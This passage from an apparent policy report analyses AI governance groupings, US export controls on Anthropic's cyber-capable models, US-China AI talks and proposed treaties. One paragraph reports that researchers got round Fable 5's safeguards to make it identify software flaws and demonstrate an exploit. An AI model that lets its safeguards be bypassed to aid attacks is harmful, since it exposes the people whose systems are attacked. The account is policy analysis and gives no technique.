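| Malaysia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vietnam | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | No | No |

The third column shows only the signatories at the call's launch. Nine more countries soon signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

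Eight of the 20 countries that launched the call also belonged to Pax Silica: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 20, only Kazakhstan is confirmed to be in WAICO, though Kenya or South Africa could be among the African founders that Reuters counted but did not name. If governments chose each arrangement purely for what it does, as Murtazashvili's idea of portfolio politics implies, membership in one should have little connection to membership in another.

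The connection may come from how the Nordic organisers recruited, since many of the leaders they already knew came from countries that worked closely with the United States. A government in WAICO may not have signed because nobody approached it. If several of the nine later signatures came from WAICO members, that would help to settle the question.

The testing network is even more one-sided. Six of its nine member countries were among the seven founders of Pax Silica, and none is a confirmed member of WAICO. The network overlaps with Pax Silica partly because both groups wanted countries with technical skills. As a result, WAICO's members have no seat in the main forum where governments compare methods for testing advanced models. A state like Singapore could pass some of that knowledge on to them, and its work with China comparing testing frameworks is a small example. In October, Wong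 proposed that interested countries pilot a scheme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. Singapore could propose the same scheme in WAICO if it joined.

### What the overlaps show about hedging

Kazakhstan meets most definitions of hedging. It has spread its ties and describes its foreign policy as one of balanced relations with all the major powers, so it comes close to passing Kuik's three-part test. It fits Lim and Cooper's definition less clearly, because neither signature weakened Kazakhstan's security at the time. If the American draft letter were sent and Kazakhstan stayed in WAICO at the risk of losing American chips, its membership would be much stronger evidence of hedging.

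Only one or two states belong to both groups, but others hedge between them without joining both. Most governments had little chance or reason to hold both memberships. Pax Silica is selective, and WAICO was less than five months old in early December. Malaysia and Indonesia belong only to the Chinese group, but their industries rely on American technology. Singapore belongs only to the American group and is expanding its AI work with China. All three hedge through what they buy, what they build and their bilateral agreements.

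Alliances predict some of these choices. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, all American treaty allies, joined Pax Silica but not WAICO. Thailand, another treaty ally, had joined neither by September. It belongs to both the American and Chinese lunar groups, so its alliance doesn't usually stop it from dealing with China. Thailand may be waiting to see whether the United States enforces its demand.

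States that sign the same agreement can also differ widely in their commitment to it. Brunei and Togo sent ministers to sign the WAICO agreement, while Vietnam's signer was the diplomat temporarily in charge of its embassy in Beijing. Vietnam may have wanted to keep the occasion quiet, or perhaps no minister was free that week. Better evidence of commitment will come when governments ratify the treaty, pay for staff, and decide which standards their ministries must follow.

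The Batam data centre contract may matter more to Indonesia than its seat in WAICO. The data centre will depend on American chips from the day it opens, and the Commerce Department's new rule could determine which Chinese companies the operator may serve. If Indonesia moved from WAICO to Pax Silica, that alone would not exempt the data centre from the rule.

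## How does private ownership of dual-use AI change a state's choice?

A foreign government that wants to use a private company's restricted AI model needs the agreement of both the company and the company's home government. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, just after the company had offered the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a model that finds flaws in software. EU officials then raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

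### Two permissions instead of one

Private companies built many of the reactors and missile parts that earlier supplier groups controlled, so private ownership is not new. But governments had paid for much of the original research, understood what the equipment could do and licensed each export. If a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promised another country a reactor and issued the licence, the manufacturer was usually glad to make the sale.

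With a restricted frontier model, the decisions come in a different order:

1. A company trains the model and learns what it can do, often before any government does.
2. The company chooses who may use the model, and on what terms.
3. The home government can press the company to change its list of users, or order it to.
4. A foreign government negotiates with both. It keeps its access only while both agree, because users reach the model over a network and never hold a copy.

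Suppose the company and its government are each 90 per cent likely to keep access open for a year, independently of each other. The foreign state then has an 81 per cent chance of keeping access. In the worked example of a safety group, a state joined only if the members-only benefit was worth more than 0.7. A guaranteed benefit of 0.8 would be enough, but an 81 per cent chance of it is worth about 0.65 on average, so the state stays out. The state would accept more doubt about access to a more powerful model. If that access were worth 1.5, it would join even with a 50 per cent chance of keeping it.

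### A model that finds flaws in software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

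Defenders and attackers both start by reading software to look for flaws. The defender then writes a repair, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos Preview could do all of this. In OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine.

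A developer can block dangerous requests, but this can also block legitimate users, since a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may type the same words. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release dual-use abilities like these to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has filters that also block many harmless requests.

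#### What outsiders lose

Some of the benefit reaches everyone. When the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, anyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not their government has access to the model, so economists would call the repair a public good. But partners can also scan their own private code, which is a club benefit because only partners receive it. No partner will check the tax system that a small country's finance ministry commissioned 20 years ago, so states with old or unusual software lose the most by not being partners.

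Repairs can even make outsiders who are slow to update less safe for a time. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated yet.

Exclusion also harms insiders, because attacks spread. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how malicious code in 2017 disrupted hospitals across England and more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. If a bank in Frankfurt cannot find the flaws in its systems, an attack there could reach its partners in New York. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts made a similar argument when they asked the American government to lift its June restrictions.

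American officials had a reasonable argument for restricting access, since each additional user is another chance for theft or misuse. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told its June summit that the government was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack, The National reported. But while a leak could hurt anyone, the harm from exclusion falls first on countries that had no part in the decision.

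### Who got access, and who had to wait

Control over the list of users passed back and forth between Anthropic and the American government.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, become eligible | Anthropic, after working with American officials and others |
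| 12 June | All users lose Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release | The American government barred foreigners, and Anthropic could not check nationality |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations regain Mythos 5 | The American government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic, after the government lifted its order |
| 1 September | Approved partners get Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
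| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

Britain did best at first. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found it was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That month, an Anthropic executive said British banks would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

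That early access did not win Britain an exemption from the American order in June. Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, although comparable American organisations got the model before its release.

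Anthropic has not explained why it skipped the UK's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites British officials who feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. It also notes that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release days earlier, so skipping the tests may have been one company's decision about one model.

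Japan had to ask a foreign company for access to Mythos to help protect its banks. The government and several banks received access on 2 June, and the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the country was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

The European Commission negotiated for weeks and sent officials to San Francisco before Anthropic made its offer to ENISA. HWSW's Hungarian report *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* explains that the company also needed special permission from the American government, which generally opposed sharing the model abroad.

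The terms were still open when the offer became public. According to Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, one unsettled question was how much of EU systems Anthropic would be able to see through Mythos. A scan of a government network produces a list of its weakest points, so the customer has to trust the supplier as well.

Accounts disagree about whether ENISA had access before the June order. The Next Web's article on the Brussels talks lists the agency among the organisations that the order cut off, while its *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes an offer still under discussion. The second version is more likely, because the Commission's spokesman had spoken only of possible future access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, nine days after Anthropic released the model's successor.

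Australia was among the countries that regained Fable 5 in July but not Mythos, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*.

Anthropic's selection rule put small states at a disadvantage. For most of the organisations it added in June, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank serving everyone in Singapore would reach about 6 per cent of that number, while a company making software for banks in 50 countries would qualify easily. A small state's best hope was therefore often that its suppliers had access.

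A government could also turn to another developer. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its restricted cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, before Anthropic made its offer to ENISA. A second developer helps if one company refuses access, but not if the American government, which has authority over both companies, orders them to refuse.

### What the American government did

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Developers may voluntarily give the federal government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners receive them, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, also a law firm summary, stresses that the order disclaims any power to require a licence before release.

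American agencies may learn of a dangerous new ability up to a month before a foreign state's own experts do, and could use that month to repair American networks. The foreign state benefits if the tests catch a problem before the model reaches its hospitals, but it has no way to judge how good the tests are. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August the White House showed its testing framework to a group of companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

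#### The order of 12 June

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it sent Anthropic an export-control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

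Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tested other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, once the company had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

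Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch" for foreign users. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that it should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The first two weeks support his reading, since American customers lost the models too. The next stage supports it less well, because American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government.

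Even if nobody meant to hurt allies, the order means that a careful government should now plan for losing a model on a Friday evening, with no reason given and no date for its return, despite its alliance with the United States. American policy statements would also have been a poor guide. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the White House had ruled out mandatory licensing shortly before it imposed controls that critics considered a form of licensing.

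The government could also restrict access without a legal order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it gave to officials, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign customer may never learn why a company agreed to a private request like this, whereas it can read a published rule and ask for an exemption.

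Companies can influence the government too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying cut the testing period in the executive order from 90 days to 30. A shorter period lets foreign customers get new models sooner, but with less testing. No foreign government had a formal role in that decision.

#### The White House accord

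On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that under the accord, developers should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and report the results to an independent board committee.

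Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

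A foreign hospital would benefit if these controls stopped a model from misbehaving, and its government would have given up nothing in return. But in each of the four layers, oversight ends with the company's own board. If an auditor found a serious weakness, a foreign ministry would learn of it only if the company or the American government chose to share it. The accord also does not promise that foreign users won't be cut off, which was the problem they faced in June.

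Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. On 30 November he proposed that the government be able to halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI*. Anthropic had complained in June that there was no transparent process based on technical facts. A law might therefore make American decisions easier to predict, though the United States would still make them.

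### Companies as diplomats

Five days after the June order, Amodei had lunch with Trump and the other G7 leaders in Évian, France. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei suggested that its members cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips that excluded China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies on anonymous sources. The sources also said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed that the United States could lead.

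Anthropic would have gained from such a coalition. It had just lost the foreign customers for its two best models, and a scheme for trusted allies would have brought many of them back. The proposal may still have been sincere, but a government in those talks was hearing from a company that had a product to sell as well as expertise on the danger.

The companies wanted different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and give impartial analysis of risks. He told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). A state with friends on both sides would find it easier to join Altman's forum because his proposal did not involve excluding China from the chip trade.

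French President Emmanuel Macron discussed options for access with Amodei and planned separate meetings with Meta and OpenAI, while also leading talks among the heads of government, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

Leaders at the G7 summit considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls it a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The summit ended without a binding commitment. Countries outside the G7 had reason to worry, because a formal list of trusted partners would show who was not on it.

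In November, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI went further and signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which the American government did not sign. Eight of the ten companies that signed in Paris had sent executives to the lunch in Évian, so France had spent months building that relationship. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord but stayed out of the Paris Call. The White House accord therefore covered more of the large American developers, while the Paris Call covered more European ones.

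A developer can keep the promises on testing and reporting that it made in Paris, but it cannot promise a foreign state that the model will still be available next month if the developer's own government objects. If the United States had signed, its officials could have promised not to block access, but they could not have made a company build the product, keep it running or sell it at a price a small country could pay.

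Anthropic also made more detailed promises to its home government than it did in Paris. After the June order, it offered American officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and threat reports before publication. It promised foreign governments nothing comparable at the time. They will have to negotiate for the same treatment, and few can offer much that a company needs.

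Some of the companies' own staff may side with foreign governments. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, one policy advocate said that people working on frontier models in California wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" and doubted that the American government was acting in good faith, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The remark is second-hand and the speaker is unnamed, but it suggests that the views a chief executive presents abroad may not be shared by everyone at the company.

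### Chinese open-weight models as the outside option

A government that distrusts both an American company and the American state can download an open-weight model, the strongest of which are Chinese. Once a ministry has the file, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can take it back. The ministry can also search its own code for flaws without sending it to a foreign company, which avoids the question that ENISA had to settle with Anthropic.

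A ministry that runs its own copy of a published model still depends on others. A large model needs advanced chips, which the ministry probably has to import, and the developer may stop publishing new versions. A copy from 2026 will still work in 2028, but attackers will have newer models. The ministry would also have to check the model for hidden weaknesses itself, and many small states lack the staff to do that.

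Open-weight models are a problem for a safety arrangement mainly because their release is permanent. When Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5, every user got it at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. People who hold a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. If evaluators discovered in March that a model helped people make a pathogen, no group of governments could recall the copies downloaded in February.

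Chinese models appear to be a partial alternative to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws that prompted the June order, but this is limited evidence of its ability because those flaws were fairly simple and several older American models found them too. The German Marshall Fund, writing after the July release, thought Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but cited reports that they could do most of what Fable 5 did.

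In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or as early as December 2026. It warned that some of these models might lack safeguards against misuse, but it did not say that the models would be Chinese or open-weight.

Adoption is harder to measure than ability. Chatham House observes that most countries depend on some part of the American technology industry, while others prefer Chinese open models. A company that sells access to a model knows its customers, but nobody has a full list of who runs a downloaded model, and a copy on a ministry's own machines may never be counted. Even if there were few known users, many governments could still have a copy ready in case they needed it.

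A free model lowers the value of access to a restricted one, even if the free model is worse. Suppose access to the restricted model is worth 0.8 to a state, but the state already gets 0.5 from a free model. Joining the group then adds only 0.3, far below the 0.7 needed in the worked example. If the next restricted model were worth 1.3 and the free one had not improved, joining would add 0.8 and the state would sign. The incentive to join depends on the gap between the two models, which can change several times a year.

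### Does access attract states or drive them away?

Frontier models may give the United States and its companies an unusually strong reward to offer other states, but those states may look for alternatives if the reward can be withdrawn overnight. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School said in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but lead allies to reduce their dependence later.

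Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) helps to test these views. They observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub, and the institutions to use that power, can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 Iranian banks lost access to it under European rules that the United States had pushed for.

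The June order is a clear case of the chokepoint effect. The American government had authority over the company and an export-control office that could write the order. It did not need anyone else's consent, whereas it had needed European help with SWIFT.

There is less evidence for the panopticon effect. OpenAI gave officials the details of its partners, and Anthropic promised them early threat reports. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. None of this shows that American officials read what foreign customers type, but a foreign defence ministry would be wise to assume that they might one day demand access to it.

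Governments' actions in the weeks after the order mostly support the first view. The model was valuable enough that allies asked for it back when they lost access. Britain asked for an exemption. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Thirteen days after the order, 35 governments signed the American statement on AI opportunity at the Pax Silica summit. No government is known to have refused to sign because of Anthropic.

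The evidence for hedging consists mainly of speeches and plans. Politicians in France, Germany and Finland called for European models or for pooling computing power with other middle powers. The Commission published its main package on technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. France's domestic intelligence agency did announce in June that it was replacing software from the American company Palantir, but that was a different product.

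The Commission's later action plan, published in July, includes both stronger European testing and secure access to advanced models. A hedging state would behave this way, maintaining its relationship with the models' suppliers while gaining some protection in case that relationship fails.

The history of SWIFT suggests that leaving a hub is slow. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019, after the United States restored its sanctions. The channel completed a single transaction and closed in 2023. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival service with few members is almost useless.

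AI models are different in this respect. A ministry can use a Chinese model to search its software for flaws even if no other ministry does. Leaving an American AI supplier should therefore be easier than leaving a payment network, if the alternative is good enough. The second view becomes more convincing as the gap between restricted and open models narrows. While the gap is wide, governments can complain about their dependence but will probably keep asking for access.

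Macron told the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. He was bargaining, and many people have kept buying it, but a safety group would need to address that fear before it could use access as a reward. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls. The American government could also promise some notice before a cut-off, or let hospitals and banks keep using a model for defence while officials investigated.

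A long notice period would have a serious drawback, because a government may need to stop a dangerous model within hours. It could more easily promise to treat domestic and foreign users equally. In June, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners were still waiting, although the reported weakness did not depend on a user's nationality.

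## What can other states do if the United States and China set the terms?

Hedging between the United States and China works only while the two compete for partners. If they agreed on rules for frontier AI and enforced them together, a state that lost access to American chips could not turn to Chinese ones and would have almost no alternative. The two governments began regular talks on AI in 2026 but have settled very little.

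### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit created boards to manage trade and investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes agreements to improve communication on AI risks to the first two summits jointly, but the specific measures date from September.

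Officials held the first dialogue on AI that month, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI therefore shared an agenda with tariffs, so either side could in principle trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another session in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported. (Another of the eight was the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo.)

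InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says the US-China channel for communicating about AI incidents has no start date. The two governments also haven't defined an incident or decided what information they would share. It is unclear whether Beijing would have to notify Washington if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network. Trump also ruled out slowing American development or sharing much with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

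On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither government is known to have published results from a November session.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. VOA could not find this understanding in any written statement, according to its *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same interview, Bessent said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that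 AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a single drone's choice of target, but the second might not.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

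| Subject | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Written agreement by both sides, and a first session in September | Published results |
| Incident channel | Written agreement by both sides | A start date, and a definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | An American expectation | Any sign that it has begun |
| Human control of military AI | An oral understanding, as Bessent describes it | A text, and a definition of a major action |
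| Joint guardrails | An announcement by Trump | Content and a timetable |

Even the written promises may take time. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Two months later, officials were still working on it, slowed by disagreement inside the American government, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

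#### What the talks mean for everyone else

While they discussed shared risks, the two governments kept competing in third countries. An American rule announced on 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Three of the five belong to WAICO. The rule covers Singapore even though it belongs to Pax Silica and had just signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four days after the rule's announcement, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, governments that had joined the American grouping for investment would lose much of that investment.

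American officials also disagree about how hard to press partners. Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon, said at the start of December that Washington was not forcing Asian countries into an "existential choice" between the two powers. That is hard to reconcile with the draft letter telling AI partners they could not join competing initiatives, though Colby was talking about defence.

China has avoided presenting the talks as a deal in which two countries set the terms for everyone else. Asked in September whether a bilateral dialogue was enough for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). This allows China to bargain with the United States without telling WAICO's members that their views no longer matter. The US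 government rejects global governance of AI, so it has no similar commitment to reconcile with the talks.

Other governments kept working on their own texts. The Paris Call appeared between the September and November summits, and Britain proposed its Manchester Compact 11 days after Shenzhen. The timing does not show that either was a response to the bilateral talks, but both would let other states take part in discussions that the United States and China could otherwise hold alone.

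### A treaty run by two governments

The most detailed plan for joint American and Chinese leadership comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group. It thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

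They start with the two powers because most frontier development happens there, but they also need the other states to take part. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty limits the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

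| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban would begin well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

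#### Who decides

An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the director of a technical body that runs the system. The United States and China would be its first members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. It could invite other states to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote. In urgent cases, the director could act alone to change a limit for 30 days.

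The council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands or South Korea would therefore have a better claim to a seat than a larger country with no part in making chips.

#### What it asks of other states

Members would have to stop large training runs on their territory and give the technical body supervised access to the code and data of medium-sized ones. They would also have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and bring it into a declared site under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university could own such a group, and the rule would reach well beyond the largest companies.

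The restriction on research may be the hardest demand to meet. Governments would have to ban work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and punish scientists who continued it. They would also have to accept up to 20 surprise inspections a year.

#### What members get, and what happens to the rest

Member states could normally buy AI chips, keep using existing models and develop AI for narrow purposes such as drug discovery. Buying chipmaking machinery would be harder because both council members would have to approve each sale. These two would also pay for the regular budget.

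States outside the treaty normally could not buy chips or the machinery to make them. At first, they could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring. A country like Kazakhstan, which plans a large data-centre industry but has no chipmakers, would have to join the treaty or drop the plan.

A state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed the agreement, would face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could use force only as a last resort, and would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Scher and colleagues base the case for force on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would reject using force so early.

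They describe freedom from such attacks as a reason to join, which makes the offer partly a threat, though a state with no interest in building superintelligence could ignore it. The rules are also unequal in practice. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding that it had broken the rules, but Kenya could not. Any member could legally act alone against a superpower that cheated, but very few would dare to.

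The case for accepting this is that a treaty binding both leading developers would protect Kenya far more than an equal treaty that neither joined. People everywhere, including in poorer countries, could also keep running existing models under the freeze. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the limit, many of them open-weight.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel of September 2026 would count as such a step. But nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 limits what either may build, and Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

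### Could middle powers force a halt?

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, assume that the superpowers will not move first. They propose that middle powers form a coalition and use trade to push both of them into the kind of inspections that the treaty describes. It would work in steps:

1. Governments sign, but nothing takes effect until the signatories have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people. No early signer has to face a superpower alone.
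2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. If an outsider crosses agreed red lines in AI research, members respond together with sanctions, then embargoes, and finally economic isolation. Acting together spreads any retaliation among them.
4. In extreme cases, members claim a right to self-defence against the research itself.
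5. As the coalition grows, staying outside costs more. Eventually one superpower may join because this would leave its rival isolated.

The last step of the plan relies on rivalry between the United States and China. A coalition that could never defeat the two together might still matter a great deal to each of them if each feared that the other would join it.

The population threshold is hard to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over 20 per cent of world output but less than 10 per cent of the world's people. To reach the threshold, they would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The 20 countries that launched the Call for Control have only about 6 per cent of the world's people, even though the text they signed required almost nothing of them.

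The main objection is that members depend on the two countries they would be pressing. They buy chips, cloud services and weapons from the United States, and minerals and electronics from China. Either country could also offer to spare the first member to leave.

Suppose ten members each lose 1 to retaliation, and a halt would be worth 3 to each. With a 40 per cent chance of success, each has an expected benefit of 1.2 and a net gain of 0.2. A superpower then offers to stop punishing any member that leaves, and one departure would cut the chance of success to 35 per cent. A state that leaves has an expected benefit of 1.05 and loses nothing to retaliation, so every member wants to leave. Leaving is a mistake only if it cuts the chance of success by more than 33 percentage points. The departure of a country with an irreplaceable industry might do that, but most departures would not.

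A member that left would face the coalition's trade restrictions, which would keep some members from leaving. This works only if the coalition is already an important market for them. The plan also has to start early because, as its designers accept, a government that thought it was close to superintelligence might tolerate enormous economic losses to get there.

### Building a frontier model together

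A group of middle powers could also try to stop depending on other countries' models by developing advanced AI jointly. Researchers at Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have published a blueprint for doing this. Joint development would reduce the risk of another cut-off like the American one of June 2026, because Washington could not withdraw a model that Canada, France and Japan had trained on their own computers. The joint owners could also decide to test the model more thoroughly than a company racing its competitors would.

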